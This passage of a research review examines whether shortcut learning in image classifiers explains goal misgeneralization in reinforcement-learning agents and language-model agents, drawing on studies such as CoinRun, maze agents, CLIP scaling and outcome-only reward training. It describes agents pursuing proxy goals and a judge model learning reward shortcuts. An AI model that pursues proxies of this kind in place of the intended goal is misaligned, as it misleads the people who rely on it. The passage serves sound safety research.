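| People | 97.9 | 96.5 | 76.3 | 99.9 |
| ResNet-50, standard training | 79.5 | 83.2 | 27.6 | 92.4 |
| ResNet-50, modern training | 86.7 | 94.3 | 61.8 | 94.8 |
| CLIP, trained on images with text | 94.9 | 95.9 | 75.8 | 98.4 |

The standard network kept 80 per cent of its accuracy without texture but only 28 per cent without local shape. This suggests that it relied mainly on the contours of parts. Removing local shape also reduced people's accuracy the most, though they kept 76 per cent. A network with the same ResNet-50 architecture but a better training recipe kept 62 per cent.

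The 80 and 28 per cent figures are harder to compare than they look because the alterations differ in strength. In Burgert and colleagues' measurements, the smoothing filter left about half of the texture signal, while the six-by-six shuffle left less than a fifth of the shape signal. Shuffling also creates artificial edges between patches, and some modern training recipes include similar distortions, which may have prepared those networks for the test. Comparisons within a column are safer because the people and networks all saw the same altered images. They show that each alteration affected the standard network more than it affected people, and that better training reduced the difference.

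This revision weakens texture as an example of a shortcut. The contours of an object's parts belong to the object, unlike the grass around a cow, so a network that relies on these contours has learned an incomplete version of the intended rule rather than an unrelated one. What counts as a shortcut also depends on the task. Burgert and colleagues found that networks trained on satellite images relied more on texture, but texture largely defines fields and residential areas. Networks trained on medical images relied more on colour, which doctors also use in some diagnoses.

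In Cotra's hypothetical "thneeb" example, a network classifies objects by colour. The standard ResNet-50 kept 92 per cent of its accuracy on greyscale images, so a preference for colour isn't universal among image classifiers. This is consistent with her example, because she imagined objects whose colour predicted the label perfectly, which is rare in natural photographs.

The second fault on the list is good evidence for the availability account. If networks classified by texture partly because it filled the picture, they relied on the larger cue, just as the ResNet-18 relied on the larger of two coloured shapes. Hermann and colleagues mention a supporting experiment by other researchers, in which pretrained models classified more and more by shape as the researchers faded the background texture. The cue-conflict experiment may therefore illustrate the mechanism behind premise 2 even if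 it is weak evidence about texture as such.

### Larger models and more data

The classifiers discussed so far are small by current standards, and CLIP's near-human profile in the table might suggest that larger models trained on more varied data avoid the problem. In *Scaling Vision-Language Models Is Not Enough to Mitigate Bias*, Sarridis, Kompatsiaris and Papadopoulos (2026) tested 194 publicly available CLIP-type models with 63 million to 3.6 billion parameters, trained on 13 million to 12.8 billion image-text pairs.

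A vision-language model of this type has one network that converts images into lists of numbers and another that does the same for text. Training moves each image's list closer to the list for its own text and further from the lists for other texts. To classify a picture, a researcher writes a phrase for each category, such as "a photo of a jeep car", and picks the category whose list is closest to the picture's. This is called *zero-shot* classification because the model isn't trained on the task itself.

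Sarridis and colleagues measured ordinary accuracy on ImageNet and worst-group accuracy on the celebrity photographs, where gender is the one spurious attribute. Their third test, UrbanCars, has two spurious attributes, the background and a nearby object. Each image shows an urban car (such as a sedan) or a country car (such as a pickup) against a city or country background, next to an object such as a traffic light or a cow. This gives eight groups, and in the hardest ones both the background and the object match the other type of car.

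They then calculated how closely the models' ranking by size matched their ranking on each test, using a correlation that is 1 for identical rankings and 0 for unrelated ones.

| | ImageNet accuracy | Worst group, one spurious attribute | Worst group, two spurious attributes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of parameters | 0.68 | 0.48 | 0.05 |
| Amount of training data | 0.59 | 0.57 | 0.41 |

Larger models were clearly better on ImageNet, but their advantage disappeared when there were two spurious attributes. The amount of training data remained a useful predictor. ImageNet accuracy did not reliably predict performance on UrbanCars, the hardest test. Three models that scored between 83 and 85 per cent on ImageNet had worst-group accuracies of 86.4, 73.6 and 31.2 per cent on UrbanCars.

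Correlations across such a varied collection can mislead because the larger models also tend to differ in design and training data. Sarridis and colleagues therefore compared all 26 pairs within 11 sets of models that differed only in size. The larger model did better on ImageNet in 25 pairs, by 2.6 points on average. On UrbanCars it did better in 12 and worse in 13, with an average loss of 4.2 points.

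The average loss is weak evidence that increasing model size does harm. The pairs overlap, since a set of four models makes six pairs, and the individual results vary widely. As size increased, worst-group accuracy went from 82.4 to 34.4 and then 50.4 per cent in one set, and from 72.8 to 48.8, 70.0 and then 78.4 per cent in another. Size seems to have had no dependable effect on resistance to two shortcuts at once.

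Results for separate groups of UrbanCars images suggest why. The correlation between model size and accuracy was 0.52 when the background and object both agreed with the car, and 0.16 when both disagreed with it. The correlations between the amount of training data and accuracy were 0.53 and 0.54 for the same two groups. Larger models seem to have become better at using context, which helps when the context agrees with the car.

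The quality of the training data also appears to matter, but the evidence is mixed. Models trained on one carefully filtered collection of about two billion images averaged 78.7 per cent on UrbanCars, against 54.1 for models trained on an unfiltered collection of similar size. Sarridis and colleagues attribute the 25-point gap to curation alone, though the two averages cover different sets of models. In the same results, filtered and unfiltered selections of about a billion images from a single source both averaged 62.0 per cent on UrbanCars, but the filtered one led by 81.1 to 52.7 on the celebrity photographs. Across seven sets of models matched on architecture, those trained on curated and larger collections tended to do better.

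Zero-shot testing limits what the study can establish about shortcut learning. Researchers know exactly how often the background matched the label in the Waterbirds training data, but nobody knows how often pickups appeared beside cows in the billions of web pages used to train a large model. A wrong answer may therefore reflect a learned correlation or a phrase that describes the category badly. Phrasing does affect the results. When Sarridis and colleagues repeated the test with 80 other phrasings, the correlation between model size and worst-group accuracy on UrbanCars rose from 0.05 to 0.19. Zero-shot accuracy also measures only what the model uses. Larger models might represent the car more clearly and still give the background too much weight. Retraining the last layer would test this possibility.

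### Support for premises 1 and 2

Waterbirds and the celebrity photographs directly support premise 1, provided that "often" means "often when another available feature strongly predicts the label". The study of 194 models suggests that the weakness persists in models with far more parameters and training data, although it cannot trace each failure to a correlation in that data. The last-layer retraining results limit the premise to the features that networks use. The work on texture removes one of the premise's best-known examples and shows that what a single architecture relies on can change a great deal with its training.

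The artificial data sets are stronger evidence for premise 2 than the photographs. Their inputs are plain lists of numbers, and networks still relied more on the simple or amplified feature, so the cause cannot be specific to images. The experiments that weakened the background in Waterbirds connect this mechanism to images. BERT's reliance on negation words is consistent with the same cause in text, but Sagawa and colleagues did not vary the availability of those words.

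There is much less support for the other half of premise 2, that the cause does not lie in labels. Shah, Tamuly and colleagues, Hermann and colleagues, and everyone who worked with Waterbirds trained their networks on examples with a correct answer attached. The vision-language models learned from text that came with the images, not from category labels, and they also failed when the context conflicted with the object. This hints that such failures don't require labels, but no one in that study manipulated availability to test whether it was the cause. None of these experiments involved a reward for a course of action.

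## When a learned shortcut counts as a goal

A classifier that recognises cows by the grass around them relies on a poor cue, but it does not act to produce grass. Premise 4 makes the stronger claim that what agents learn under similar conditions is a goal. Most of the evidence comes from small agents that researchers trained from scratch by reinforcement learning. These agents are intermediate between classifiers and language models, because they act over many steps but have never learned from text.

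### Perception, decision and outcome

A shortcut can affect what an agent detects, what triggers one of its acts, or which outcome it pursues. Suppose a robot is trained to load dirty cups into a dishwasher, and every dirty cup in training stood on the kitchen table. The robot might learn a shortcut in perception, recognising dirty cups by their position and so also loading clean cups from the table. It might learn a shortcut for a single decision, such as starting the dishwasher whenever people leave the room, because people in training left after meals. Or it might try to keep the table empty, in which case it would hide the cups in a cupboard or throw them away when the dishwasher is full.

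A robot with any of these shortcuts could get a perfect score in training, but only the one that pursues an empty table clearly has a proxy goal. In the terms Abdel Sadek and colleagues use, starting the machine when people leave is a shortcut policy, and valuing an empty table is a shortcut reward function. When conditions change, a shortcut policy goes wrong where its cue is missing or misleading, while an agent with a shortcut reward function can use all its skills to reach the wrong outcome.

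Ngo and colleagues give the example of an agent that plans using two learned models, one of the world and one of reward. Improving the world model normally helps the agent in new situations. But if the reward model is systematically biased, improving the world model can make the agent better at pursuing the wrong goal.

### Three criteria and four systems

Three kinds of behaviour suggest that a system pursues an outcome. It reaches the outcome through different actions in different circumstances. It finds another way when something blocks the usual one. And its choices between options that did not appear in its training are coherent, meaning that a single ranking of the options predicts them.

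Shah and colleagues use a less demanding definition, in which behaviour is consistent with a goal if it can be viewed as performing some task well without further tuning. For goal misgeneralization, the system must also be capable of the intended task, which they provisionally take to mean that a little tuning would get it to perform that task. On this view even classifiers have goals. One of their examples is a classifier trained on pictures in which wolves always appeared with snow and huskies did not. They interpret its errors as a misgeneralized goal of detecting snow.

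This usage is consistent, but it makes premise 4 true almost by definition. The snow classifier would do nothing to find snow or keep anyone from removing it. Concern about agents with proxy goals usually assumes they would seek out or protect their proxies, so the stricter criteria are more useful here.

| System | Varied means | Recovery from obstacles | Coherent choices between new options |
|---|---|---|---|
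| Image classifier | No, it only outputs a label | No | Its scores may rank new images consistently |
| Thermostat | No, it only switches the heating | Only from disturbances that heating can correct | It has no such choices |
| Agent that runs to the end of a level | Yes, it runs and jumps as the level requires | Yes, for familiar kinds of obstacle | One relevant test, with a permeable wall |
| Agent that calls a tool whenever it sees a tag | No | No, unless it tries something else when the tool fails | None shown |

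The rule "below 20, switch on" predicts everything the thermostat does, even though keeping a room at 20 degrees in all kinds of weather can look like pursuing an outcome. If someone unplugs the heater, the thermostat will keep switching. Similarly, the rule "if the tag is present, call the tool" fully explains the tool-calling agent's behavior. If the agent found the tool disabled and got the same information another way, that would be evidence of a goal.

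### What the CoinRun agent pursues

Langosco and colleagues trained their CoinRun agent on 100,000 automatically generated levels, which varied too much for it to succeed by memorising a sequence of moves. The agent saw only the pixels on the screen. In training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level, next to a wall.

Later work often describes the result as a settled case of a learned goal. For example, *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) states that the agent "in fact learns 'go to the end of the level'". The behaviour also fits other descriptions, such as moving to the wall or just moving right. To distinguish between these two, Langosco and colleagues made the end wall permeable. The agent reached the wall in 114 cases, and each time it went through and kept moving right.

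This supports "move right", the description closest to a mere policy. A system that pressed right and jumped whenever something was in the way would behave much the same way. A better test of whether the agent is trying to reach a particular place would be a level where the only route to the end first leads back to the left.

*Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* describes an agent trained in mazes where the cheese was always in the upper right corner. When the cheese was then put in random places, the agent ignored it and went to the corner. The route to the corner differs from maze to maze and can begin by leading away from it, so the agent couldn't get there by always moving in the same direction. If having a goal means reaching the same end by different means, this agent has a better claim to a proxy goal than the paper's more famous CoinRun agent.

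In a third environment, the agent used keys to open chests and was rewarded only for opening chests. Training had twice as many chests as keys, so keys were always worth collecting. When Langosco and colleagues reversed the ratio, the agent went out of its way to collect all the keys before opening the last chest, although half of them were useless. Sometimes it spent the rest of the episode trying to reach the key icons in the corner of the screen, which showed how many keys it held. This behavior combines a plausible proxy outcome, collecting keys, with a perceptual error about what a key is.

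Each agent's network had an actor, which chose the moves, and a critic, which estimated how much reward would follow and guided the actor's training. In 950 images from CoinRun, the critic's estimate was much higher at the end of a level than elsewhere, and the presence of the coin made no discernible difference. In the test with the permeable wall, the estimate peaked just before the wall, but the actor kept going past it. The critic had therefore learned a different proxy from the actor. This makes it harder to identify an agent's goal from its internals, because the part of the network that most resembles a record of what the agent values did not match what the agent did.

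### A formal definition

Langosco and colleagues also define goal misgeneralization mathematically. Their definition compares two explanations of a trajectory τ, the sequence of positions and moves that a system produces. Either the system is an "agent" pursuing some reward function R, or it is a "device" following some fixed rule d from observations to actions. Each explanation is an average over the possibilities, weighted by prior probabilities η:

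p_agent(τ) = Σ_R p(τ | R) · η(R)

p_device(τ) = Σ_d p(τ | d) · η(d)

Goal misgeneralization occurs when the system gets a low reward in the new environment and p_agent is on average larger than p_device, which means its behaviour is easier to explain as pursuing a goal than as following a rule. That goal is not what earns the reward.

One test of the definition used a grid of 20 by 20 squares. One set of trajectories always took the shortest path to the square where the goal used to be, and the calculated probability that an agent had produced it was 0.9999. Another set moved at random except when it crossed one memorised path, and its probability was 0.07. The definition therefore distinguished a failure of goals from a failure of capability.

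Langosco and colleagues tested the formal definition under favourable conditions, however. They generated the trajectories by formula to imitate these failures, without using a trained network. Their devices were also very simple, responding only to the kind of square directly in front of them. They did not include rules such as "go up to row 5, then turn right", and a richer set of rules would make it harder for a trajectory to qualify as an agent's. Langosco and colleagues acknowledge that the calculation quickly becomes intractable in complex environments. The claim that the CoinRun agent has a goal therefore rests on observations of its behaviour, without support from the formal definition.

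### How much variety in training is enough

The CoinRun failure became much rarer when 2 per cent of training levels had the coin in a random place. Shah and colleagues repeated the experiment with a different learning algorithm and let the coin appear anywhere in the last fifth of the level. The agent learned to find coins anywhere, so in this case a small departure from the usual position was enough to change what it pursued.

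The two teams' results differ slightly on whether the original agent responded to the coin at all. Langosco and colleagues calculated how often an agent that could not see the coin would run past it, and their agent missed it somewhat less often than that. Shah and colleagues found that their agent earned nearly the same reward when they made the coin invisible, which suggests it touched the coin only by accident.

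Other environments needed more variety. When Langosco and colleagues placed the cheese at random within a region around the corner, the agent kept using location as a proxy until the region was quite large, even though the proxy was imperfect. Similarly, the networks kept using a simple feature when a complex one predicted the label better.

Proxy goals can also come in degrees. In one of the grid worlds that Shah and colleagues built, an agent was rewarded for collecting apples and penalised when monsters caught it. Shields gave no reward but destroyed monsters on contact. In training episodes of 25 steps, monsters were almost always present, so collecting shields was useful. In test episodes of 200 steps, the agent often destroyed all the monsters, then kept collecting shields and got fewer apples than an agent trained on the longer episodes. Its behaviour lay between pursuing the intended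 goal and always preferring shields to apples. Agents trained on episodes of 100 steps learned to stop collecting shields once the monsters were gone, because they had encountered situations without monsters in training.

### Training against the worst case

All these remedies require the designer to add the right kind of variety, which is hard for someone who has not yet noticed the proxy. Abdel Sadek and colleagues propose a method that automatically searches for informative cases using *regret*, the difference between the best possible score in a level and the current policy's score.

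Ordinary training optimizes the average score over a fixed mixture of levels, so it may never correct a mouse that always runs to the corner if the cheese is rarely anywhere else. *Minimax-regret* training adds an adversary that chooses the levels where the current policy has the most regret. For this mouse, the adversary would keep choosing mazes with the cheese away from the corner, and running to the corner would score very poorly.

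Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove that training to minimize worst-case regret works in the ideal case. The proof assumes that the policy can observe the whole level, so some policy is optimal in every level and the smallest possible worst-case regret is zero. If training comes within ε of that minimum, the policy's expected regret is at most ε on any mixture of levels from the same space, including the mixture found in deployment.

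They then tested the method in three grid worlds: cheese in a corner, cheese on a dish, and keys and chests. Ordinary training led to goal misgeneralization until the share of levels that distinguished the true goal from the proxy reached about 10 per cent in the corner and key tasks, and about 1 per cent in the dish task. In these levels, the misgeneralizing agents still scored highly on the proxy, competently reaching the corner or the dish when the cheese was somewhere else. The strongest version of the adversary prevented the failure in all three worlds at every nonzero share they tried, down to one level in 100,000.

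That version used an algorithm written for the task to calculate the exact best possible score in each level. When it had to estimate that score from the agent's own attempts, it did worse than ordinary training in the key task, where the agent seldom got a high score by chance and so the estimates were poor. An adversary that only selects among existing levels also can't help if none of them separates the proxy from the true goal, so in that case it needs a way to create levels that do.

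To fix the shortcut on Waterbirds, Sagawa and colleagues needed a label for the spurious feature in every image. Minimax-regret training has the advantage of not needing a description of the proxy, but it requires that designers can train the agent in situations that reveal the proxy and that the reward is correct there. Both conditions are easy to meet in a maze where a program places the cheese.

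### A misleading partner and a redundant question

Researchers designed most of these environments to produce the failure. Shah and colleagues admit that such examples give little information about how likely the failure is in practice. They also report an example they found in an agent developed for another purpose, to study how agents learn from others.

The agent moved through a three-dimensional world full of obstacles and had to visit coloured spheres in a certain order. The order changed at random in every episode, so the agent could not guess it, and trial and error was inefficient (DeepMind, 2022). During training, the world often contained an expert bot that visited the spheres in the right order. The agent learned to follow the bot and to remember the order if the bot disappeared partway through.

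Once the agent was trained, Shah and colleagues replaced the expert with an "anti-expert" that visited the spheres in a wrong order. The agent followed it skilfully around the obstacles and scored far worse than an agent moving at random. The agent could have noticed the problem, because its observations included its rewards and penalties. When they instead turned the agent's view upside down, it got stuck, which was a failure of capability.

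The reward did not favour staying close to the bot. But the agent was also trained to predict where the bot was, which would have made the bot's position easy for the network to extract. On the availability account of shortcuts, we would therefore expect the agent to rely on that position.

*How undesired goals can arise with correct rewards* (Shah, Krakovna and colleagues, 2022), a shorter article for general readers, describes what the agent pursued as "follow the red agent" (the bot was red). The agent could also have been pursuing the correct order still, with the bot as its only source of information about that order. Its persistence despite penalties is only weak evidence against this second reading, because it had never trained with a bot that was wrong. The two readings differ on whether the shortcut lies in the outcome the agent pursued or in how it found out what to do.

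Their language-model example used Gopher, which has 280 billion parameters. Its prompt contained ten sample dialogues in which a computer asked the user for the unknown values in an expression such as x + y − 3, then evaluated it. Every sample had two unknowns. Gopher then handled expressions with one or three unknowns correctly. When an expression had no unknowns, it asked questions like "What's 6?" before answering, although the prompt told it to give the value once it knew all the variables.

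Shah and colleagues describe Gopher's misgeneralized goal as asking the user at least one question before answering. By the stricter criteria this is a shortcut in a decision, because the rule "ask, then answer" accounts for the behaviour, and Gopher had no obstacle to overcome or choice of means in the test. The example also involves no reinforcement learning or change to the model's parameters. It does show that a pretrained language model can extend a pattern from ambiguous examples in an unintended way.

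### A preference that came from a colour channel

An agent trained to reach a yellow line went to a yellow gem instead of a red line, so it seemed to favour colour over shape. To investigate this preference, Ramanauskas and Şimşek trained over 1,000 agents and tested them in more than 10 million episodes (*Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning*, 2023).

The original test had two flaws. Shrinking each picture to the size the agent received made the line invisible about half the time, but the gem only about a fifth of the time. The gem's yellow also differed slightly from the line's. A follow-up experiment therefore used a simpler maze with clearly visible objects in pure colours, where a trained agent needed about 4 steps to reach an object and a random one about 96. The first agent trained in this maze still preferred the yellow gem to the red line.

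The researchers then trained 100 agents in the same way except for the random seed, which set the network's starting weights and the training levels. Most of these agents also preferred the yellow gem. But when the alternative was a green line instead of a red one, many chose the line. These agents now seemed to favour shape over colour, although the shapes had not changed.

The explanation is that computers store each image as three grids of numbers, called channels, for red, green and blue. Yellow is a combination of red and green, so an agent can find a yellow line using only the red channel or only the green one. An agent that uses the green channel sees the green line and the yellow gem but has trouble seeing the red line. When the backgrounds were black, which removed other differences between the channels, the agents split about evenly between a red line and a green one, and many had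 no strong preference.

An agent's choice between the red and green lines also predicted its choice between the yellow gem and the red line, explaining 56 per cent of the variation among agents. The channel therefore accounts for much of the apparent preference, but not all of it. One agent, for example, favoured the green line over the red line and the red line over the yellow gem, as if it responded to shape.

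In a further experiment, Ramanauskas and Şimşek trained 512 agents to reach a white line, which is visible in all three channels, and looked for unusual behaviour. Only one agent strongly preferred a white gem to a yellow line while remaining highly capable, though others were unusual in other ways. Outliers that occur about once in 500 agents are easy to miss, and researchers who train a single agent cannot know whether it is typical.

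The channel result suggests that the shortcut is in how these agents perceive the object, rather than in the outcome they pursue. They can be described as competently pursuing "the object" with a faulty detector for it. But a competent agent with a faulty detector behaves as if it had a proxy goal, since it will navigate a maze to reach whatever triggers the detector. This is the most direct way for the kind of shortcut that classifiers learn to make an agent pursue the wrong outcome. It applies where the agent has to recognise its intended goal, so it doesn't cover the agent that collected too many keys because keys had always been useful.

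### Predicting what 298 agents will choose

Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, tested such preferences with fewer agents but many more pairs of objects. They asked whether an agent's choices between unfamiliar objects form a coherent pattern, and whether that pattern is predictable from the agent's training.

Brown and Young trained 298 agents in small mazes to reach an object of a particular colour and shape, such as a red cross. Some agents had one stage of training, and others had a second stage with a different goal object. In some stages, the maze also held a distractor that gave no reward. Brown and Young then placed each agent in mazes with two objects and recorded which it reached first. They tested all 276 pairs of 24 objects, including some in a colour and shapes that had never been used for goals, and gave each agent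 100 attempts at each pair.

Nothing in training required these choices to be consistent. To find out whether they were, Brown and Young gave each object a score V for each agent, using the Elo system that ranks chess players. The probability that an agent chooses A over B is then

P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + 10^(−(V_A − V_B)/400))

For example, if A scores 200 points more than B, the agent should choose A over B about 76 per cent of the time. If B also scores 200 points more than C, the agent should choose A over C about 91 per cent of the time. An agent that preferred A to B, B to C, and C to A would not fit any set of scores.

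Scores calculated from three quarters of an agent's pairs correctly predicted which object the agent chose more often in 89.73 per cent of the remaining pairs, excluding near-ties in which the two rates differed by less than 10 percentage points. Guessing would be right half the time.

These agents therefore do well on the criterion of coherent choice, and they reached the objects in mazes they had never seen. However, a simple detector could produce the same coherence. If each object triggered the detector to a fixed degree and the agent went towards the stronger signal, its choices would also fit a single ranking. Coherent choices make it less likely that the agents were acting erratically, but they can't show that the agents pursue an outcome in a richer sense than heading for whatever they detect most strongly.

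Agents generally went by shape more than colour, but the influence of individual features varied widely. Crosses had the most influence, and black, the colour of the maze walls, had the least. An agent trained on a red cross strongly preferred crosses to red objects, while one trained on a red diamond preferred red objects and was only weakly drawn to diamonds. Which feature dominates depends on details of the pictures and the training, as it does with texture and shape in classifiers.

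Early training also had lasting effects. An agent trained first on a blue diamond and then on a cross still strongly favoured blue objects and diamonds. If the two goals shared a feature, the second stage strengthened the agent's preference for that feature, and the agent learned less about the new feature. For example, an agent that already preferred red objects and then trained on a red cross came to value crosses much less than an agent trained only on the red cross. The first agent could already get most of the reward by going to red objects, so there was little pressure to learn a preference for crosses.

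### How the prediction works

Brown and Young's method, called *latent policy gradients*, replaces the network's 4.8 million parameters with ten numbers. It simulates training by repeatedly changing these numbers in the direction that makes the agent more likely to choose the goal object. A table of constants, the same for all agents, specifies how quickly training changes the value of each feature and how much changing one affects the others. Brown and Young fitted this table to the agents' observed choices.

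If the ten numbers start at zero and training runs to completion, the method implies a simple rule for how much of the training object's value carries over to a new object:

value of new object / value of training object = (φ′ · Mφ) / (φ · Mφ)

Here φ lists the features of the training object, φ′ lists those of the new object, and M is a table of similarities between features, derived from the fitted constants. With the published values for M, an agent trained on a red cross should value a black cross about 69 per cent as much as the red cross, and a red ring about 25 per cent as much. The agent will therefore mostly look for crosses, even though redness and cross shape predicted the reward equally well in training.

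The method predicted the more frequently chosen object in 88 per cent of clear cases. When Brown and Young left out attempts in which the agent reached neither object, the figure was 79 per cent. A version based only on the last stage of training was right in 77 and 72 per cent of cases, so earlier stages matter. But a version that included both stages without their order was nearly as accurate as the full method. The method also worked when they fitted it to agents with one stage of training and applied it to agents with two.

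The table M in effect measures availability. The results fit Hermann and colleagues' account of classifiers, in which a more available feature gains more influence when several features predict equally well. This is evidence that the mechanism in premise 2 does not depend on labels. It is weaker than the Waterbirds evidence because Brown and Young inferred availability from the agents' choices and did not manipulate it. However, the successful predictions for new kinds of training make the inference less circular.

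Brown and Young trained each agent with only one random seed, and Ramanauskas and Şimşek had shown that the seed can change what an agent prefers. The many related training sequences partly compensate, since a pattern that holds across dozens of agents is unlikely to depend on one seed. A more serious limitation for the argument about pretrained agents is that every agent used a convolutional network that worked from images, as most of the classifiers did. The results support transfer from classification to reinforcement learning when the type of network and the type of input stay roughly the same. The lasting effect of early training suggests that what a language model learns in pretraining could also influence its later goals. But the early training in these mazes was also reinforcement learning, on another coloured shape, so it doesn't show what preferences, if any, a model acquires from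 predicting text.

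## How training a language-model agent differs from training a classifier

The maze experiments show that agents can favour available features when they are trained on rewards instead of labels. But the developers of a language-model agent also state the task in words, reward whole sequences of actions that the agent chose, and start from a model that has already learned from text. Each of these differences could strengthen or weaken the tendency to learn shortcuts. Even if availability has the same effect in classifiers and language-model agents, another part of agent training might outweigh it.

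### The task is stated in words

Labels alone can leave it open whether "cow" means the animal or the grass, but an instruction to an agent can settle the question.

*Measuring Inductive Biases of In-Context Learning with Underspecified Demonstrations* (Si, Friedman and colleagues, 2023) measured how much such instructions helped GPT-3, an early large language model. The prompt contained 16 labelled examples, and the model's parameters did not change. Two features predicted the labels equally well. For instance, the positive reviews were all about films and the negative ones all about restaurants, so the label could stand for sentiment or topic. The test used 1,200 cases where the two features implied different labels, such as praise for a restaurant, to show which feature the model used.

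They compared a base model, trained only to predict text, with a version that OpenAI had also trained to follow instructions. The two models also differed in their pretraining data, so instruction tuning may not explain all of the difference in their results. In the table, the "standard" feature is the one each data set was built to test, such as whether one sentence follows from another, and the "alternative" is a feature such as length or word overlap. The first row gives the percentage of conflict cases in which the model used the feature, and the other rows give the change in percentage points.

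| Added to the prompt | Base model, standard | Base model, alternative | Tuned model, standard | Tuned model, alternative |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 39.5 | 46.9 | 59.1 | 30.5 |
| An instruction naming the feature | +1.6 | −2.4 | +12.2 | +24.2 |
| An explanation before each label | +14.4 | +14.3 | +6.9 | +33.8 |
| Conflict cases for half the examples | +12.9 | +18.6 | +9.4 | +21.1 |

Instructions barely affected the base model. They affected the tuned model slightly more than the conflict cases did, which are the usual remedy for a classifier. But when instructed to use the alternative feature, the tuned model did so only about 55 per cent of the time (30.5 plus 24.2). Instructions worked much better for some features than for others. When the task was to judge whether one sentence follows from another, an instruction raised the tuned model's use of genre by more than 40 points but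 lowered its use of word overlap by 3.8.

*Task Ambiguity in Humans and Language Models* (Tamkin, Handa and colleagues, 2022) found a similar contrast with simpler sentences. "The duck is in the canyon", for example, mentions both an animal and an outdoor place, and two labelled examples were not enough to tell whether the label depended on the animal or the place. When an instruction named the feature, people were almost always right, and the largest models trained with human feedback came close. Base models did poorly even at 175 billion parameters, as did smaller models trained with human feedback.

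Tamkin and colleagues then trained a base model on 272 prompts from four of their six tasks. Each prompt contained enough examples to reveal which of two features mattered. On the other two tasks, whose features had not appeared in this training, the model matched the best feedback-trained model at working out the rule from examples. Training on similar prompts in which only one feature varied produced no improvement. The model had apparently learned to use evidence to decide which rule the user meant, a general skill that should make shortcuts less likely.

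These models are now several generations old, and neither study went on to reward a shortcut through reinforcement learning. If a shortcut earns the full reward on every training task, an agent gains no extra reward by following the instruction. Training on many tasks with different instructions should help, because a rule that ignores the instruction would then fail on some of them, but these experiments do not test this.

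### The agent produces its own training data

Developers can also train a language model on example answers, much as they train a classifier on labels. This is *supervised fine-tuning*. Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025), in *RL's Razor*, set out the formulas that the two methods minimize:

supervised fine-tuning: −E[log π(y | x)], with y taken from fixed examples

reinforcement learning: −E[A(x, y) · log π(y | x)], with y sampled from the model

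Here π(y | x) is the probability that the model gives response y to prompt x. The *advantage* A compares the reward for y with the rewards for other responses to the same prompt. *On-policy* training uses the model's own current responses.

Supervised training can teach a model a rule it has never used, but reinforcement learning can reinforce a shortcut only after the model has tried it. If the starting model takes a shortcut once in 10,000 attempts, it has about a 10 per cent chance of taking it at least once in 1,000 attempts, but will almost certainly take it within 100,000.

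*Learning Style, Forgetting Semantics* (Liang, Jin and colleagues, 2026) derives an exact version of this for a simple linear model that gives one of two answers, worded in one of several styles. For the parameters that determine the answer, the reinforcement-learning step equals the supervised step multiplied by the model's probability of answering correctly. If that probability is 1 per cent, the reinforcement-learning step is a hundredth the size of the supervised step.

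A shortcut can spread quickly once the model has found it. In an invented example, a model uses the intended method in 30 per cent of its attempts and a shortcut in 1 per cent, and all its other attempts fail. The shortcut always earns the reward in training, while the intended method is harder and earns it half the time. If each round of training makes the model imitate its rewarded attempts, the ratio of intended method to shortcut falls from 30:1 to 15:1 and then 7.5:1, and after five rounds the model uses the shortcut more often. In practice the model would also get better at the intended method, which would slow or stop this process. The example illustrates why Langosco and colleagues expected a proxy to have an advantage if it yields reward more often.

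Sampling affects both whether training ever reaches the proxy-pursuing policy in the theorem by Abdel Sadek and colleagues and what evidence the agent encounters. The Waterbirds network was trained on its 240 conflicting images in every pass through the data, whereas an agent that always opens the first search result gets no evidence about the others. This lack of evidence could entrench a shortcut, though that is an argument rather than an experimental finding.

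Liang and colleagues prove that, in their linear model, on-policy training avoids a kind of error that supervised fine-tuning can cause. In supervised fine-tuning, the model copies its teacher's style as well as its answers. If the teacher prefers one wording more strongly for one answer than for the other, copying this preference can change which answer scores highest. The model then makes mistakes on both the old task and the new one, even though every example it copied was correct. Reinforcement learning that rewards only correctness does not change the model's style and causes no such errors.

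The proof assumes exact gradients, an accurate reward and a starting model with no preference between styles. It also assumes that no other feature of the prompt accompanies the correct answer, so it does not cover shortcuts such as relying on grass. It still suggests that reinforcement learning avoids spurious habits that come from incidental regularities in somebody else's answers, which are one source of such habits.

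### One reward for a whole episode

A label that picks one of 1,000 categories can carry about 10 bits of information. A pass-or-fail reward carries at most one, and the agent may have produced thousands of *tokens* (words or pieces of words) to earn it. Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs*, a survey of the field, describe the typical reward as zero at every step until the end. The basic policy-gradient formula is

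∇J = E[ Σ_t ∇ ln π(A_t | S_t) · G_t ]

J is the expected reward, S_t is the situation at step t, A_t is the action the agent takes at that step, and G_t is the reward still to come. If the only reward arrives at the end and later rewards count in full, G_t is the same at every step. Training therefore strengthens every action in a successful episode, whether or not it contributed to the success.

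For example, suppose an agent makes four attempts to find out when a bridge was built. It needs to read an article, and it sometimes checks today's date, which is irrelevant. In the third attempt it misreads the article. The average reward is 0.5, and the last column shows each attempt's reward minus this average.

| Attempt | Reads the article | Checks the date | Reward | Credit for each step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
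| 1 | Yes | Yes | 1 | +0.5 |
| 2 | Yes | Yes | 1 | +0.5 |
| 3 | Yes | No | 0 | −0.5 |
| 4 | No | No | 0 | −0.5 |

Checking the date receives +1 in total even though it is irrelevant, while the necessary step of reading the article receives only +0.5.

A step with no effect on the outcome can receive credit by chance, but more attempts tend to correct this. The credit estimate varies a great deal but is unbiased, as Yang and colleagues' survey notes, so such a step earns zero credit on average. However, if chance establishes a harmless habit early on, the reward provides no pressure to remove it. Averaging also doesn't help with a true shortcut, which raises the reward in training and so consistently earns positive credit.

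*RightDiff* (2026) provides some direct evidence that rewarding only outcomes encourages shortcuts. It trained language models to judge which of two responses was better. One model was rewarded only for the right verdict, and another was also rewarded for identifying the differences that justified it. Both earned similar rewards for their verdicts. But as training went on, the outcome-only model's reasons steadily matched the reference evidence less, and it reached more correct verdicts without that evidence. Its shortcuts worked on simple tests but failed on harder ones. The result concerns a judge that compares texts, not an agent that acts in an environment.

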